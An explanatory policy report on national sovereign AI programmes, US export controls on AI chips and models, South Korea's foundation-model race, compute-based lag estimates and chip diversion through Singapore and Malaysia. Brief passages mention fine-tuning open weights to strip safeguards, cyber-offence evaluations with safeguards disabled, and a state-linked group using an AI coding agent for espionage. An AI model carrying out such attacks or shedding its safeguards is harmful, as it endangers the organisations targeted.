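# National self-sufficiency programmes for frontier AI and the effectiveness of export controls

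## National AI programmes, export controls and dual-use risk

About 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable AI systems is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government AI projects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15. The CNAS figure is based on a count of large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so the split may have changed somewhat since.

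Other governments have begun to pay for their own AI capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index grew from one such project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. Governments give many reasons, including jobs, local languages and the protection of sensitive data. Another is that a foreign supplier, or the government that regulates it, can cut off their access. This happened in June 2026, when a US order to Anthropic led the company to switch off two of its models worldwide.

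Export controls work only on things that the target country cannot make or get elsewhere, so a national programme that succeeds in replacing foreign chips or models also weakens the controls on them. Those controls exist because AI is dual-use. Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that US law applies this term to items that have civilian uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank's own engineers can also find them for a thief. Dual-use risk is the danger that a system intended for a legitimate use will be put to a harmful one.

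### What a national AI programme consists of

A national AI programme is a government-funded project to build AI computing, models or data at home for strategic reasons. Governments mostly call this "sovereign AI", though the phrase suggests more independence than they usually intend. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, and rules out literal autarky. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty", since real systems mix domestic and foreign parts. It is more exact to ask how self-sufficient a programme is, meaning how far it could continue if foreign suppliers stopped serving it.

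The answer differs by layer. The bottom layer is chips, especially accelerators, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. A computing centre combines thousands of accelerators with the power, cooling and networking that let them work as one machine. Engineers use the centre to train models on data such as text, code and images. Every layer needs skilled people, and CSET thinks that policy discussions often neglect talent.

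A South Korean project that CNAS lists shows how uneven self-sufficiency can be. Under a science ministry programme, a Korean consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom trained a large language model, A.X K1, from scratch. But the main training run took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. If Nvidia stopped supplying South Korea, A.X K1 would still run on the chips already in the country, though a larger successor would be hard to train.

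### Training a model, running it and releasing it

Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its predictions improve. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights active at any one time, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A.X K1 has 33 billion active weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When the US government added model weights to its control list in January 2025, it set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifty times higher, and covered only models whose developers had kept the weights private.

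Running a trained model (inference) takes far less computing per question than training the model did, but it continues for as long as people use the model. A country may have enough chips to run a strong model for its ministries but far too few to train one.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the file on servers they control and let customers query the model over a network, so they can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Developers of open-weight models publish the file and cannot recall it. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), including to remove its safeguards. CNAS finds that most countries with model projects start from open weights because fine-tuning costs a fraction of what a competitive new model would.

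### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign destinations or persons. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of controls on dual-use items. The State Department handles weapons. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which describes each item by technical parameters and gives it a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090.

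Items on the list can still be exported, but the exporter may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 sellers of advanced AI chips needed a licence to export to about 40 countries. They also needed one to export anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Unlisted items can also need a licence under "catch-all" controls, which, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, apply when an item is destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for a military use in an embargoed country.

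The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending a chip on from Malaysia to China is a re-export, and the sender needs a licence just as an American exporter would. Handing the chip to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now also counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, so a data centre can need a licence even if its chips stay where they are.

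Knowledge can also leave a country without any shipment. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The June 2026 order to Anthropic likewise applied to foreign nationals in the United States and, for its first two weeks, to the company's foreign employees (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

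That order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use without first writing a general rule to tell one company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. Woodward and Rogoyski note that BIS published no criteria for the June decision and at first made no exception for allies. For a government that relies on American suppliers, this is probably the most worrying part of the export control system, because compliance cannot guarantee that BIS won't send such a letter.

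Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule. This rule places a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Hardly any factory can make a leading chip without American design software or tools, so the rule covers nearly the whole market. A national programme that buys its chips from Taiwan, or has its own designs made there, therefore still needs US permission.

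All these provisions apply to things that move, but a customer can rent computing power without any chips moving. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. In November 2026 it issued a rule against large-scale rental of AI chips to Chinese companies, without the new statute it had earlier urged Congress to pass. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule.

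Other countries have their own licensing systems. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the nearest thing to a common standard. It succeeded the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Its members agree on lists of dual-use and military items, which each member applies through national law. The Arrangement cannot license or stop a shipment. Its members decide by consensus, and they include Russia but not China.

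AI also fits the control lists poorly. Unless an entry names it, software is generally controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if the item's controlled performance requires it. Both tests are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which is not made for a particular weapon. Anything in the public domain is generally exempt, which complicates controls on published weights. SIPRI adds that the member states have never codified which military uses of AI deserve stricter treatment, and that network transfers are much less visible to the authorities than physical shipments.

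### US controls on AI, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: BIS restricts China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own.
- October 2023: New rules reinforce those controls, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also bar exports to third countries of chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but do not say whether renting counts, a gap that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.
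- December 2024: BIS adds eight entries to the control list, revises eight more, and extends its jurisdiction over items made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The changes cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covers some model weights. A separate rule sets due-diligence procedures for chip factories and packaging firms.
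- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Many accounts date its rescission to this month, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.
- June 2026: BIS uses a letter to control access to two of Anthropic's models. The more widely used one returns to foreign customers on 1 July.
- November 2026: The rental rule takes effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts: a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese and other embargoed-country companies above a set volume, a further one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the formal removal of most of the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates,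 with an exception for preapproved entities, which other law firms' summaries leave out.
- December 2026: Congressional leaders agree to attach three more chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At the start of the month they are not yet law.

The November rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips but deleted the list entry for model weights. As of December 2026, BIS therefore controls frontier chips by published rule, but it has no list entry for frontier models and would have to use letters to control them.

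### Four measures of effectiveness

People who disagree about whether export controls work are often measuring different outcomes. At least four outcomes matter for national programmes, and a control can do well on one and fail on another.

Delay is the time an export control adds before its target reaches a given capability. The declared purpose of the December 2024 rules was to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Any estimate of delay depends on a guess about what China would have done without controls. Delay is also temporary. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the government had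 largely dismantled those restrictions by 2000.

The capability gap is how far behind the target stands on a given date, and its measured size depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American closed models. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models 28.5. The evaluators also set 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine. The best closed models managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe result, on about 20 of these tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Woodward and Rogoyski, who relay these results, add that the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare maximum ability rather than the products that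 customers get. Neither result shows how much of the gap is due to export controls.

Export controls impose costs on both the target and the state that applies them. The target pays more for worse chips, or pays to build its own industry. The controlling state's companies lose sales. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in the Chinese market in the three months to October 2026, and has told investors to expect no revenue from there. The 2018 Act allows for such losses. The factors Cremean draws from it include a control's effect on American development, the state of development abroad, and whether the control actually limits the technology's spread. Allies can bear costs as well. The United States long kept the ability to deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite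 navigation systems.

Export controls can reduce the controlling state's visibility into foreign AI development. A foreign company that rents chips from an American cloud provider leaves records in the United States. If it moves to domestic chips in a domestic data centre, American officials have to rely on intelligence or on what the company chooses to publish. The political scientists Farrell and Newman, whose work Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI, distinguish between the power of a state at the hub of a network to cut others off and its power to monitor the traffic. Using the first power drives customers away, and the state can then no longer monitor them. A denial that caused a two-year delay could therefore leave the controlling state worse informed for much longer.

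Most of the 67 countries with national programmes are not the intended targets of American controls. But prohibited users may still obtain chips or computing time through a data centre in a friendly country, and that country's own programme may eventually produce something dangerous.

### Spread of danger, or resilience

The case against national programmes is that they put dangerous capabilities beyond control. Each additional developer holds another set of weights that someone could steal, leak or publish, and answers to another government that might use the model for attacks. As a programme becomes self-sufficient, foreign suppliers lose the ability to influence it by threatening to withdraw, and outsiders may have no other way to do so. The harm could also reach other countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that if powerful models become widely available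 and cause harm such as failures in other countries' critical infrastructure, governments may start to worry more about shared safety than about dependence. Even a programme whose current model is harmless builds up computing centres and skilled staff that a government could later use for other purposes.

Supporters of the programmes reply that concentration is dangerous too. In June 2026 businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. Defenders increasingly use such models to find and repair flaws, so a country without them may face attackers with better tools. Privacy is another concern. Chatham House reports growing unease, even among allies, about a 2018 US law that lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. Accountability is also a motive. According to the Atlantic Council,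 some governments hold that, without global rules, an AI company answers only to states where it is physically present. If the developer is domestic, a regulator can inspect its premises and a court can summon its managers.

The first publicly reported cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI gives some support to each side. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers used a commercial American model with closed weights, so they did not need a national programme. But their requests passed through the systems of Anthropic, which was looking for misuse and could report it. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have monitored their requests.

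Much of the disagreement depends on how good the programmes' models become. A model well behind the frontier adds little danger while stronger open-weight models are free to download, but it is also a poor substitute for a frontier model that a foreign government has withdrawn. The accountability argument depends instead on whether a government that has funded a developer, and may want its model for the armed forces, will also restrain that developer.

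## What national programmes build and what they still import

Most national AI programmes start with computing. Of the 184 projects in the August 2026 update of CNAS's index, 59 per cent are infrastructure, such as data centres, supercomputers and schemes that share out computing time. Another 32 per cent build or adapt models, and 9 per cent assemble data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

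The equipment in these centres is largely American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and US companies also sell servers, networking and cloud software to many of these projects. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually ends up relying on American chipmakers instead. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such centre outside China operating without US technology in the near term.

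More than three-fifths of projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 per cent in April to 37 per cent in August. The rise may reflect growing independence, but the share also depends on who counts as a partner. The index entry for SK Telecom's A.X K1 lists eleven partners, all Korean, although the company trained the model on Nvidia chips.

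The CNAS index includes only projects with material public funding, but it counts them equally regardless of size. A $4.2 million grant for shared computing at the University of Cape Town, which hopes for about 100 users in its first year, counts as one project, as does a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Projects that span two layers are counted in both. The investment totals are even less precise, because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. By those totals, ten governments account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The index is therefore better evidence of what governments want than of how much computing they have.

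Governments also seem to plan for only part of what they import. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and compares them with 117 policy and regulatory documents. About a third of the references in those documents concern four elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data sits, and national datasets. About a third of the elements are never mentioned. These gaps tend to be in materials, packaging and networking hardware, where a shortage can stop a computing centre just as a shortage of accelerators can.

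### South Korea's foundation-model project

South Korea has one of the few programmes that cover computing, models and data together, and its technical reports disclose an unusual amount about where the inputs come from. In 2025 the science ministry chose five company-led teams to build foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The state lends the teams chips, supplies them with data and eliminates teams in rounds. The original target was 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months, according to 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*.

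The first round ended in January 2026 in a dispute over what counts as a Korean model. The ministry had planned to keep four teams but kept three, amid controversy over whether some had relied too heavily on foreign technology. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, faced that allegation and was eliminated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). NC AI was also eliminated. When the ministry reopened a place, neither company wanted to try again, and a startup called Motif Technologies took it. For the next round, the ministry raised the marks for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15 and had its expert panel check that each model met a minimum standard of independence, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

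"From scratch" normally means training starts from random numbers instead of another developer's weights. SK Telecom says both of its models meet this test, but much else in them came from abroad. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the successor to A.X K1, the company took its method for handling long texts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its largest source of English web text was a dataset published by Nvidia. SK Telecom also used "stronger open-source models" as well as its own to generate training text.

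How much a programme's reliance on foreign methods and data matters depends on what the programme is for. A supply cut would not leave A.X K2 worse off for having used published methods and datasets that SK Telecom has already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them. A model built on downloaded foreign weights would also keep running. The stronger argument for training from scratch is that engineers learn to do it, and could do it again if foreign developers stopped publishing. But if the Korean teams need foreign models to produce their training text, that loss would affect their next generation of models.

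The second round did not reward technical independence highly, giving 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user tests. Motif had written its own architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into word fragments) and low-level chip code, and its Motif 3 had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of AI tests. The ministry still dropped Motif in August because it had done less well on usability. The other three teams advanced, as the Korea Times reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry plans to choose the final two in February 2027.

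For the third round, each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from 768. The ministry values this at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won in total, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. By October the government had decided this was too little and proposed a separate "Frontier AI" project with 4.7 trillion won of public money, about forty times as much. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion would buy training data and 25 billion would bring in 20 researchers from abroad, according to 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*.

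More than four-fifths of a budget meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI would thus go to one American supplier, under US export jurisdiction. The government knows about the risk. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that when vice science minister Ryu Je-myung announced the August results, he said export controls were becoming a reality and gave this as a reason to have strong domestic models. The programme reduces Korea's exposure to a letter like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June. It does little to protect Korea from a refusal to license chips, and the larger project would make such a refusal more damaging.

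### How far behind the Korean models are

The ministry says the gap between Korean and foreign models is closing, but in the same announcement it dropped Motif, whose model had the best Korean score. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Korean model scored 32 in January against 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Motif 3 scored 47 in August against 63 for Claude Opus 5, so the gap fell from 19 points to 16, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위* (서, 2026) lists the remaining teams' scores as 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, which puts the best of them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.

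By December, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index, on which A.X K2 scored 9 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, a Chinese report relaying the Korean outlet The Elec, puts the main Korean models between 8 and 14. The fall from 35 in August to 9 suggests that the August score overstated A.X K2's ability, or at least that the older tests no longer separated strong models from weaker ones very well. It hardly means that the model became less able, since the two versions of the index are not comparable.

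LG's newest results suggest the opposite. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, which it made in eight weeks by training its July model further. LG reports a score of 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The July model had scored 16.9. But these are LG's own measurements, and Flash is the lighter of DeepSeek's models, as 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. On a software engineering test, another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was still about five points ahead. A gain of nearly 58 points in eight weeks probably reflects how well the team prepared for that type of task more than the model's general capability.

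### Estimating the lag from training compute

Benchmarks change too often to give a stable measure of the lag, so training compute is a useful second way to estimate it. By the usual rule of thumb, A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar figure from SK Telecom's own plan, which assumed 1,024 chips each sustaining 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 75 days, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

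In the initial configuration, each chip ran at only about a quarter of the expected speed, partly because communication between machines was slow. SK Telecom's engineers roughly tripled the speed by dividing the model differently across the chips and using less precise arithmetic, and the company increased the number of chips to 1,536. A team that had never trained a model of this size would presumably have got much less out of the same hardware, which is one reason to count people as a separate layer of self-sufficiency.

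Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as A.X K1. The newest models have probably used more, which would make the gap at the end of 2026 even larger.

This ratio can be turned into a rough capability lag. Let F be the compute of today's frontier model and C the compute that a programme can afford. Training methods improve, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year by some factor g. After t years, reaching today's frontier takes F/gᵗ. The programme catches up with today's frontier when this equals C, which gives

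gᵗ = F/C, or t = ln(F/C) / ln g.

| Programme's training compute | F/C | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A.X K1 | 250 | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Ten times A.X K1 | 25 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Same as A.X K1, with a frontier three times larger | 750 | 6.0 years | 3.7 years |

On these numbers, a programme with A.X K1's compute would reach Grok 4's level in about 2030 if g is 3, or 2028 if g is 6. Frontier models will have advanced further by then. The second row is roughly what South Korea might hope for from its larger project. It may be too cautious, since 10,000 chips is over six times the number SK Telecom used and each chip is two generations newer.

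The third row shows a programme whose budget stays flat. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Cheaper chips help both leaders and followers, so the programme's F/C grows at about the same rate as the leaders' spending. With g at 3, each tripling of the ratio adds a year to the lag. A government therefore has to keep increasing its budget just to stay the same distance behind, which is a much harder commitment than a single large purchase of chips.

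All of this depends on g, which is very uncertain. Researchers have to infer it by comparing models from different years, which also differ in their data and in how far their developers prepared them for the tests. For example, A.X K2 used about 15 per cent less training compute than A.X K1 and scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks, but much of the improvement may come from better-chosen data and extra practice at the kinds of task in the benchmarks. Estimating g from this comparison would require knowing what A.X K1 would have scored with more compute, and SK Telecom did not train such a version.

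A single value of g may also be wrong in principle. Some improvements may help only in very large training runs, so a small programme would gain less from them than the leaders do. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, and a follower gets these only when somebody publishes them or changes jobs. The calculation also leaves out the computing a model uses while answering, which can raise its performance a good deal without more training.

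By contrast, copying shortens the lag. A follower can train on the output of a stronger model instead of learning everything from raw text, as SK Telecom did for part of its data. This probably explains why Korean scores in August were better than the compute estimate would suggest. Motif 3 scored 47, only four points below GPT-5.2's score in January. If the two scores are comparable, the lag is closer to one year than to three or five. Some people accused the teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Even so, a model trained on another model's answers may come closer to matching it on familiar kinds of question than on new ones, and the December scores are consistent with that.

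The compute estimate is probably best read as the lag of a programme that had to work alone, with published methods but without stronger models to learn from. This is the relevant case for a state that expects to lose access to foreign models.

### If foreign supply stopped

If exports were cut off, other countries, such as South Korea, could keep running the models they hold on the chips they have. They would lose deliveries of new chips and, depending on the terms of the export order, access to models on foreign servers. Programmes differ mainly in how much they have installed and whether they could keep improving it.

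India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and in the first half of 2026 it added one of its largest computing clusters. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at about $1.14 billion. The mission supports models such as Sarvam AI's, which are meant for India's many languages and could keep serving Indian users from Indian data centres after a cut-off. Singh and Sengupta are less sure that India could maintain these models, citing a lack of skilled developers and of a coordinated way to update or correct models after release. In their formal model of self-sufficiency, control over models depends partly on data capacity multiplied by computing capacity, so a country that is strong in one and weak in the other gains little. India looks like such a case, because it has plenty of data but imports its chips.

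Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch and could keep running and adapting it, but it could not be as sure of building a larger successor. Liu and Turobov find that companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, but that only one element is produced or operated in Switzerland. Most of these companies' factories are in other countries, whose governments decide what may be exported.

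Japan's position is probably stronger. It has disclosed more investment than any other country in the index except perhaps the United Arab Emirates, and if that money is spent on chips and they are installed, Japan could keep more systems running for longer than India or Switzerland. Japanese companies are also present in many layers of the supply chain, though with few elements in each. Japan could withhold these elements in return, which might make a supplier hesitate to cut Japan off, but they would not let Japan build a leading AI system by itself.

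According to CNAS, the United Kingdom is one of only a handful of places, including India, South Korea and Taiwan, with working programmes for computing, models and data. It has also tried to secure American supply by agreement. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes the UK's technology deal with the United States as perhaps the closest thing so far to a well-designed import arrangement, but notes that it has stalled. If American supply ended, Britain would be left with its own computing centres and whatever weights it held. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write from a British university, think most states can control where models run, on what data and under whose rules, but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders.

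### Uses for a model behind the frontier

The number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and CNAS judges that all of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some are useful anyway. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta. Because translation has a fairly fixed standard, once a model is good enough the canton loses little if a better one exists, and it gains from keeping the documents on its own machines.

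In other tasks, how good a model must be depends on the opponent. 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가* reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the government had looked into whether its existing project could produce a model fit for cyber defence and concluded that it could not. The question came up after April, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find old software flaws by itself. A Korean model that would have been an excellent defensive tool in 2024 is of limited use against attackers with 2026 models. The larger project is partly a response to this, but Ryu said in an interview that competing on equal terms with American companies would be unrealistic and that the aim is to come close to the best Chinese models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). Whether that would be enough for cyber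 defence depends on which models the attackers have.

Leicht argues against building national models at the frontier because these projects fail slowly. A government that has invested in one keeps hearing that it is going well, and puts off negotiating for reliable access to foreign models until it is too late to get good terms. It may also push its ministries and companies to use a worse product to protect the investment. South Korea's planned public service, "AI for Everyone", has rules of this kind. At least half of its usage must come from Korean models that the consortia running it developed themselves, and at least another 30 per cent from other Korean companies' models. The government says the service reaches 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services, but has not published how it measured this.

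However, Leicht accepts that a trailing model is a useful fallback if a country loses all access to better ones. He suggests that allies could share the cost, with a developer such as France's Mistral as a common reserve for Europe. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also includes sharing among its four strategies. The other three are specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI powers, and hedging by using AI from several countries.

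A fallback model is only useful if there are enough chips to run it. A government can store the weights indefinitely, but if a whole economy had to move from foreign servers to a domestic model within a few days, the accelerators would already need to be in place. Korean developers have already faced this problem on a small scale. LG published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, but the model has about 750 billion parameters, and developers told the company they lacked the equipment to run it. LG decided to run the next version for them on its own service.

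## How chip controls work when buyers and data centres multiply

Because national programmes rely on American accelerators, each new computing centre is another place where chips can be diverted or rented to a prohibited user. The US government has to watch more buyers every year, most of them in countries where its officials have no powers of their own.

### From the chipmaker to the tenant

Nvidia rarely delivers accelerators directly to their users. A server maker typically mounts eight in one machine, a distributor or cloud company buys the machines, and a data centre houses them. Tenants then rent the computing power over a network. Diversion, the movement of a chip from its approved buyer or use to a prohibited one, can happen at any stage.

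| Stage | How diversion can happen | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | The buyer hides its parent company or the real destination | BIS if the sale needs a licence, otherwise only the seller |
| Distributor | It resells to a customer it has not disclosed | The chipmaker, if orders outgrow the known customers |
| Server maker | It builds for a shell company | Its own compliance staff, who hold the serial numbers |
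| Transit | Someone relabels or reroutes the crates | Customs, if it inspects goods that are only passing through |
| Data centre | The owner removes servers after installation | The landlord, the power company or a visiting inspector |
| Tenant | It rents on behalf of a prohibited company | The cloud operator, from its accounts and bills |

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, involves many of these stages. US officials suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to China and began examining it in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which compiles press reports. In February 2025 Singapore opened its own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports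 that these companies had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without their entering the Singapore market. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imports its own servers and chips and puts them in rented data centres, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). The landlord of such a building doesn't own the chips and may not know who is using them.

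The supplier's records were in the United States, the shipping records in Singapore and the servers in Malaysia, and the governments shared little information. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to inspect the company. In July it asked the United States to help get the server maker Supermicro to cooperate. It repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI from September, but received only limited information, according to Berita Harian's *MHA* (2026). In February 2026 the Singapore police found too little evidence that a former chief executive had committed an offence over the server declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

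On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Megaspeed denies exporting chips to China and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*). There were no public charges as of 1 December.

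### The 2025 plan for a world of many buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 can be read as an answer to this problem. BIS would limit how much computing power could go missing in any one country, so that it would not have to rely on telling honest buyers from dishonest ones.

The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The worldwide licence requirement covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

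BIS sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced no cap. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, could expect refusal. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027, and could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States.

Two kinds of sale fell outside the country caps. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year, needed no licence. Companies that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting could also apply for trusted data-centre status, which the regulations call "validated end user". A trusted company from the top tier could build in most of the world without separate licences, but could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent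 in any one country outside it. A trusted company from the middle tier could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

The small-order exception was probably the weakest part of this design. Thirty shell companies, each ordering 1,700 chips, could together have obtained as many chips in a year as a middle-tier country's whole cap allowed, and BIS would have had to discover that they were connected. The caps also depended on chips staying in the country whose cap they counted against.

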